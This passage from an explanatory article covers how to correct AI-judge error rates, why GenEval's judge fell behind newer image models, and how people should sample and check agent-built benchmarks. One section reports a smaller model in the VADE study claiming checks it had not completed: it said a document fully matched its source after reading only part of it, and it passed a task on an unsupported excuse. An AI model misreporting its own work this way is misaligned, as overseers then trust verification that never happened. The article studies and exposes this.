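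where *n* is the number of test pictures and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe pictures in the calibration set. With 10,000 test pictures and 200 calibration pictures of each kind, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the rate itself. The middle term, for specificity, contributes 97% of the variance. Testing a million pictures instead of 10,000 would hardly help. Cutting the standard error to a quarter of a point would take roughly 9,600 labelled safe pictures, almost as many as there are pictures in the test.

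The calibration set in the first version of the example had 60 safe pictures and 40 unsafe ones. With so few pictures, the corrected rate of 4% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true rate could be close to zero or above 10%.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of item. When the judge flags few items, most labels should go to the kind it rarely flags, which here means safe pictures. For the judge in the running example, their rule gives about 15 safe pictures for every unsafe one. When violence is rare, violent pictures in the calibration set do little to make the corrected rate more precise, though evaluators naturally want plenty of them.

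### How well the corrected intervals work

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. They simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels per evaluation. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of the runs. The interval from the raw score almost never did, except near the few accuracies where the judge's errors cancel out. The interval from the corrected score contained the true accuracy in close to 95% of the runs at every accuracy tested.

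They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people prefer each of six chatbots to a random opponent. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the labelled pairs served as the calibration set. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots. The intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

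### When human labels do better on their own

The company could also ignore the judge, have people label a random sample of the pictures and report the share they find unsafe. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of human labels to calibrate a judge that then labels an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the calibrated judge can do better only if both are above about 85%, and they must be much higher when failures are rare. In the running example, specificity would have to exceed about 99.3%.

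Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on the Chatbot Arena data, and calibrating a judge did not beat labelling alone for any of them, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, calibrating GPT-4.1-mini did beat labelling alone.

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two sources. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

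estimate = *h* + *λ*(*p* − *p*ₛ).

Here *h* is the share of a labelled sample that people find unsafe, *p*ₛ is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and *p* is the share of the whole run that the judge flags. The weight *λ* depends on how closely the judge's flags follow people's labels and is about 0.31 in the running example. Suppose people find 1.2% of the sample unsafe, and the judge flags 3.2% of the sample but 2.88% of the whole run. The sample was probably a little more violent than the whole run, so the estimate moves down to 1.2 + 0.31 × (2.88 − 3.2), or about 1.1%.

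With 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen pictures, the three methods would have these standard errors in the running example:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |
| Correction formula | 0.55 |

The judge's 10,000 verdicts improve the estimate, but much less than their number suggests. PPI++ would help more if the judge were more accurate or the failure were more common.

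One advantage of the correction formula over PPI++ is that the calibration set doesn't need the same share of unsafe items as the run. In another of Lee and colleagues' simulations, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%, and only the formula stayed unbiased. A company can therefore calibrate on an older collection of labelled pictures, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that collection as on the run.

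That condition is easy to break. Suppose the safe pictures in the old collection are mostly landscapes, and the judge's specificity on them is 99.5%. The safe pictures in the run include boxing matches and spilled ketchup, and its specificity on those pictures is only 98%. The formula would then give a corrected rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 1%. This error is a bias, so labelling more landscapes wouldn't reduce it.

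### Comparing two models with one calibration set

When a company compares several models, it is tempting to calibrate the judge once and use the same error rates for all of them. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on each model's outputs. Suppose model B is safer than model A but likes dramatic red lighting, which the judge sometimes takes for blood. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both:

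| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 98% | 97% |
| Judge's score | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A one-point difference in specificity makes the safer model look worse, and the shared correction widens the false gap. The company would need to label about 3,800 safe pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in specificity.

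Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
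| Correction formula, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model well ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate calibration avoided this false confidence, but its interval was too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the lead about threefold, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. With a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction again put the wrong model ahead, by 21.8 points.

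With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, barely better than chance, and 0.38 for Qwen's. These values were a warning sign because the formula divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in calibration. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model, reporting both values with their uncertainty, and weakening the claim if either is low or the two differ.

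A shared correction can still mislead after passing this check, because small errors can easily decide a comparison between nearly tied models. On maths questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference in *J* was not significant with either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

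### GenEval, a judge that fell behind

Image models change quickly, so a judge calibrated on last year's pictures may have different error rates on this year's. The best-documented case is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), whose automatic judge is built from existing vision models. An object detector trained on ordinary photos outlines each object in the picture, and a program counts the outlines or compares their positions. To check colour, the program greys out the background and CLIP names the object's colour. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

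The judge was good for its time. Five people assessed each of 1,200 pictures, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five people agreed, the judge's verdicts matched theirs 91% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues listed its weak points, including overlapping objects, objects with holes and simple artistic renderings such as clip art.

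Two years later, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight image models. These are the scores for six of them when they worked from GenEval's original prompts:

| Image model | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
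| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval slightly overrated the oldest model and underrated Gemini by 17.7 points, in a field where papers often report gains of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues attribute the errors to a change in the pictures that models generate. For example, the detector's training photos usually showed dining tables from above, with chairs or diners around them. When Bagel drew a table differently, the detector failed to recognize it.

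Some of the growing gap would have appeared even if the judge's error rates had stayed the same. A judge that accepts 80% of correct pictures and rejects 81% of wrong ones would turn a true score of 42.5% into about 45%, and one of 93.1% into about 76%. Both are close to GenEval's results. When many pictures are wrong, the judge wrongly accepts enough of them to offset the correct ones it rejects, but when nearly all are right, there are few wrong pictures left to accept.

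Error rates that are the same for every model can't change the models' order, however. GenEval ranked Gemini below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first, so the judge was probably less accurate on Gemini's pictures than on the others'. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports a similar mismatch between its own models. One configuration scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the released model, which was stronger, scored 0.85.

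Newer judges can also lose accuracy as image models change. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. They asked each one whether a picture showed what the prompt described and used its probability of "yes" as the score. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a random correct picture scores higher than a random incorrect one. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of pictures that are correct, so it separates a judge's loss of accuracy from the effect of image models getting more pictures right. Each judge did well on image models older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones.

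The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, such as one for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. People judged that the best image model got every element right in 35.8% of its pictures. The new judging method, Soft-TIFA, uses a separate question for each object, attribute, count and relation, then combines the probabilities of the right answers. Its AUROC was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt, and it lost less accuracy on newer image models.

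Soft-TIFA's scores are still too high. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% where people gave 31.0%, and Qwen-Image 33.8% where people gave 26.8%. It ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they succeed. Part of the excess probably comes from partial credit, since a picture with one wrong element earns some points from Soft-TIFA and none from people.

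Evaluators may not need new human labels when they replace a judge. As Fiedler points out, they can measure the new judge's error rates on items that people have already labelled. A new image model requires more labelling, because its pictures may cause errors that don't appear in any earlier calibration set, and people have to label some of the pictures to check for them.

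## Where should people check, and how much checking is enough?

People may check an agent's work to remove bad items, to measure how many bad items remain, or to confirm the failures the agent reports. Each purpose needs a different sample.

To remove bad items, people have to read every item or start with the most doubtful ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items are faulty. Reading 500 items at random would remove about 25 faulty ones. Reading 500 items that an automatic score picks out as doubtful would remove 250 if half of them are faulty. To measure how many bad items remain, people need a random sample of the final set, because the doubtful items don't represent the rest. To confirm reported failures, they look at outputs that the judge flagged.

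### What a random sample can show

If people check *n* random items and find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* items would contain no errors only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. After 100 items with no errors, the rate could still be about 3%. To support a claim that it is below 1%, people need to check about 300 items and find no errors, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000.

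If the sample contains errors, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the share of errors in the sample and *z* is 1.96. Some results, with the 3/*n* rule for the clean samples, are:

| Items checked | Errors found | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | up to 6% |
| 100 | 0 | up to 3% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
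| 100 | 18 | 12% to 27% |
| 500 | 90 | 15% to 22% |

The precision of the estimate depends on how many items people check and hardly at all on what share of the set those items make up. Checking 100 items out of 1,000 gives a range only about 5% narrower than checking 100 out of a million. A team that checks "a random 10%" may therefore check far too few items or far more than it needs.

### Checking only what the judge flagged

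In the running example, the judge flags 288 of 10,000 pictures. If the company's staff check all 288, they will find 90 unsafe pictures and learn that the judge's precision is 31%, but they won't learn how many unsafe pictures are among the other 9,712. They would get the same result whether the judge missed 10 unsafe pictures, for a true rate of 1%, or 300, for a true rate of 3.9%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that confirming only positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. In the running example, the judge flagged all 288 pictures the staff checked, both safe and unsafe, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent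 specificity is 0%. The staff also need to check a random sample of the unflagged pictures.

### Checking the doubtful items

In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) used people to remove bad items. Their benchmark, VSysBench, tests whether a model that answers questions about pictures also obeys a system message, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's question. They combined 517 images with 22 kinds of constraint, such as answering in a fixed format or giving each object's position. For each combination, GPT-5.1 wrote a system message, a correct response and a marking rule.

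| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Candidates written by GPT-5.1 | 11,374 |
| After GPT-5.1 removed wrong answers and constraints that can't be verified | 10,208 |
| After a program chose a balanced set with high scores for realism and clarity | 2,545 |
| After a person reviewed the borderline items | 2,258 |

The human reviewer read only 302 of the 2,258 final items, or 13%, although the paper calls all of them human-verified. The reviewer checked only the 589 items with borderline scores and rejected 287 of them.

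The reviewer rejected 49% of the items they read, which suggests that the automatic scores were good at locating doubtful ones. The error rate among the 1,956 unread items is unknown. If it were 5%, about 98 bad items would remain. Reading a random sample of 100 unread items would have given an estimate of that rate and added about a sixth to the reviewer's work.

The overall rejection rate was 11.3%, but it varied between the five categories:

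| Category | Items before review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 510 | 23.1% |
| Visual processing | 507 | 12.8% |
| Content control | 509 | 10.8% |
| Style | 507 | 6.5% |
| Format | 512 | 3.1% |

Each rate is a share of all the items in its category, including the unread ones, so a category with few borderline scores could only have a low rate. The background knowledge category includes rules such as describing a landmark without naming it. Yeo and Kim attribute this category's high rate to the difficulty of writing responses that a judge can mark without ambiguity. Its share of the benchmark fell from 20.0% to 17.4%, while the share of format items rose from 20.1% to 22.0%. This is a small case of agent-legible drift in which a person made the final cut.

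### Reading every test item and sampling the rest

*MobileWorldBench* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) used both complete and sampled checking. It tests whether models can predict what a phone's screen will show after an action such as a tap. GPT-4o looked at screens from before and after real actions and wrote 4,000 yes-or-no questions with answers. It then tried to answer its own questions, and the team dropped those it got wrong, along with questions about irrelevant details such as the battery level.

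People answered every remaining question from the same screens. The team removed questions that people considered irrelevant and those where a person's answer differed from GPT-4o's, which left 1,787. Asking people for their own answer is a stronger check than asking whether GPT-4o is right, but someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will still match a wrong answer half the time. Dropping every disagreement also removes questions that GPT-4o got wrong and a person got right, and some of those were probably good, hard questions.

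Li and colleagues also built a training set with 543,000 questions and 942,000 descriptions of screen changes. It was too large for people to read in full, so they checked a subset, collecting 1,800 human responses. Automatic filtering reduced the error rate from 13.8% to 4.7%. If 4.7% applies to the questions, about 25,000 of them are still wrong. That may be acceptable in training data, though probably not in a test of closely matched models.

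### Faults that recur

When an agent builds a whole benchmark, one mistake in its code can affect every item, so people need to check the code and instructions as well as individual items. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to turn published creativity tests into programs that all run the same way. Four team members each reviewed 60 to 71 of these candidate benchmarks (68 on average). They compared the prompts with the source paper, checked that the program read the data correctly and that the scoring was appropriate, then corrected, approved or rejected the agent's work.

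The team also looked through 155 completed attempts for faults that came up repeatedly before the human review. They added an automatic check for each:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent invented a scoring rule, usually because the paper didn't define one precisely | Compare the rule with the paper's before a trial run, and require a file or section as its source |
| The agent left out the settings for the judge model | Require the settings when the agent extracts the details of the test |
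| The agent paraphrased a prompt instead of copying it | Copy prompts with code where possible, and flag any that can't be traced to a place in the source |

The most common fault was an invented scoring rule. Less common faults included turning a test with images into a text-only test and reversing the direction of a task. A program with any of these faults may still run without an error message.

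In a separate audit, Beaty and colleagues found that 23 of 35 scripts for reading a judge's reply had the same bug. If a script couldn't find a score, it recorded a zero or sometimes an unrelated number from the reply. The bug affected only 0.32% of ratings, so someone who read 100 random ratings would probably have seen no bad ones. Reading the code once is a much better way to find such a bug, and one correction fixes it everywhere.

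### Can weaker models do the checking?

Checking would cost less if a small model could do it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VADE* on a system that builds analysis tasks from public documents in finance, law and other fields. Its agents, which run mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, write a reference answer, check it, and only then write the question. The tasks use text, so the results may not apply to images.

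The team replayed the production of one finance task with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model. At each of 81 steps, Qwen started from the same files and records as the original agent and redid the work:

| | Usable as is | Needs fixes | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 33 | 21 |

The comparison probably overstates the gap, because reviewers checked Qwen's outputs directly against the instructions and sources but counted a problem in the original run only if it surfaced later. The comparison also covers only one task.

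Qwen did as well as the original agents on some narrow steps, such as checking whether a task duplicated an earlier one, but much worse at judging whether a repaired task was good enough. In the stage for repairs and repeat reviews, its output was usable at one of ten steps, compared with seven for the original run. It also reported checks it had not completed. In one case, it read about 20,000 of a document's roughly 25,000 characters but reported that the whole text matched the source. In another, a report's cover and metadata gave different dates, and Qwen attributed the difference to an upload delay without evidence and passed the task.

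A model's statement that it has checked something is not enough. The pipeline should record which files and pictures the model opened, so that a program can compare that record with the statement. A stronger model won't fix everything, either. Both runs had 14 steps where the agent created or overlooked a requirement that was unclear in the question.

Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 50 finance tasks that experts had also reviewed. Both found all five problems the experts had found, but Claude Fable 5.2 raised nine false alarms and GPT-6 Astra raised seven. Five problems are too few to show that the models rarely miss any, since a model that catches only 55% of problems would catch all five about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend using such models as a first screen and having an expert check what they flag.

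Checkers may also miss more errors when they can see the agent's answer. In the normal pipeline, a second agent works out the answer from the evidence without seeing the reference answer, and a third compares the two. Chen and colleagues took 133 defects that this method had exposed and gave the faulty answers, with the evidence, to two successive inspectors using the same underlying model. The inspectors correctly identified 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%. They often missed cases where the evidence was consistent with both the given answer and another one. The comparison favours the blind method because it leaves out any defects that only an inspector would have found, but it is still a good reason to hide the agent's answer from whoever checks it.

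### Where human checking falls short

Time is the most obvious limit on how much people can check. In an experiment described below, people took about 54 seconds to label a short text without help. At that pace, labelling 10,000 items once would take 150 hours. AgentVista's far more complex tasks took about four hours each.

People also disagree. Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance read 186 VADE tasks. One found a substantive problem in 14 tasks and the other in five, and only four tasks were on both lists. They gave the same verdict on 94.1% of tasks, but most of that agreement came from passing tasks that nearly everyone would pass. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

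*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

Given how rarely each reviewer found a problem, they would have agreed on 90.2% of tasks by chance, so *κ* = (0.941 − 0.902)/0.098 = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

One of the reviewers then re-examined the 15 tasks that at least one of them had flagged and confirmed problems in 12, which gives the published figure of 93.5% sound tasks. This second check could only lower the problem count, because it left out the 171 tasks that both reviewers had passed, so the true share of sound tasks could well be lower.

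A more serious limit is that people tend to accept a label they are shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people tagged quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without help, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. With text suggestions, GPT-4's measured F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. The suggestions didn't save time. People took 66 to 91 seconds per quote with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

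Themes are a matter of interpretation, so the effect may be weaker for something as obvious as an open wound. But even a moderate effect would ruin a check of rare failures. If the staff in the running example saw the judge's verdicts and accepted half of its 198 false alarms, they would count 189 of the 288 flagged pictures as unsafe, when only 90 are. The judge's precision would appear to be 66% instead of 31%, and the company would report about twice the true rate of violence.

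People also miss wrong labels when there is an objective answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports. They presented the figures as an AI's work but had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. Deciding whether a battle painting breaks a content policy is probably more like catching the last kind.

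Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more errors than the rest but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. In a safety evaluation, a form that asks for an explanation only when people judge a picture unsafe could push them towards answering "safe", so both verdicts should take the same effort. Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and that a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

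Finally, checking the existing items doesn't show people which ones are missing. One VADE task about a bank's community programme passed the blind check even though its scoring rejected a valid answer. The checking agent had received only the evidence selected for the task, but another source that the question allowed supported a different figure. Similarly, someone could read all 10,000 prompts in the violence example and not notice that comic strips are missing. It would be better for staff to list the requests they expect before they read any of the agent's prompts, and then look for gaps.

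### A plan for 500 labels

Suppose the company in the running example can afford 500 human labels, where one label is one person's verdict on a picture or prompt. The staff don't know that 90 of the 288 flagged pictures and 10 of the 9,712 unflagged ones are unsafe. They could divide the labels like this:

| What people label | Labels | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagged pictures | 150 | How many reported failures are real |
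| Random unflagged pictures | 250 | How many failures the judge missed |
| Random prompts the agent discarded | 50 | How many good prompts the filter removed |
| Pictures that someone else has already labelled | 50 | How often people disagree |

The staff mix the flagged and unflagged pictures in random order and hide the judge's verdicts. If *a* is the share of checked flagged pictures that people find unsafe, and *b* is the same share for unflagged pictures, the estimated rate is

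(288*a* + 9,712*b*) / 10,000.

This method uses people's verdicts directly, so it doesn't need the correction formula. On average, people will find 47 of the 150 flagged pictures they check unsafe, which implies about 90 unsafe pictures among all 288 flagged, give or take 15. About 77% of the time, they will find nothing unsafe among the 250 unflagged pictures they check. In that case, by the 3/*n* rule, up to 1.2% of all unflagged pictures, or about 117, could still be unsafe. The company can then report a rate of about 0.9%, with a cautious range of 0.75% to 2.2%.

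Labelling 500 randomly chosen pictures would give a typical range of 0.4% to 2.3%. The upper limit is similar, but the staff would have about five confirmed failures to study instead of 47. The standard error would be about twice as large, at 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.21.

The company could check all 288 flagged pictures if it needed a complete list of confirmed failures. That would leave at most 212 labels for unflagged pictures, and only if the staff skipped the other checks. Even if all 212 were found safe, up to 1.4% of the unflagged pictures could still be unsafe. Under the plan above, the staff would confirm only part of the list but learn more about what the judge missed.

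The plan measures the judge's specificity well, because every false alarm is among the flagged pictures. The result would typically be between 97.8% and 98.2%. Sensitivity is much harder to measure. If the 250 unflagged pictures are all safe, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 100%. If one is unsafe, it represents about 39 in the whole run, so estimated sensitivity falls to 70% and the estimated rate of violence rises to 1.3%. Neither estimate of sensitivity is close to the true value of 90%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study from medicine, describes the same problem when a test has few false negatives. The company should report how many missed pictures it found and a range for sensitivity, not a precise figure.

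Checking the 50 discarded prompts is enough to show whether the agent threw out many prompts worth keeping. If 16 of them are reasonable requests, probably between 21% and 46% of everything the agent discarded was worth keeping.

The staff should choose 50 pictures for a second verdict, including some that the first person called safe and some called unsafe, and hide the first verdict from the second person. The 50 should include every unflagged picture that someone has called unsafe, because one mistaken verdict on such a picture would add 39 pictures to the estimate. If the two people often disagree, the company should clarify its rule and relabel before it buys more labels.

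At 54 seconds each, the 500 labels would take about seven and a half hours. Most further labels should go to unflagged pictures, where most of the uncertainty is. If another 250 of these turned out to be safe, the upper limit on missed failures would halve to 0.6%. Even checking 3,000 unflagged pictures wouldn't be enough to show that the judge misses almost nothing, because in this example about three of them would be unsafe.
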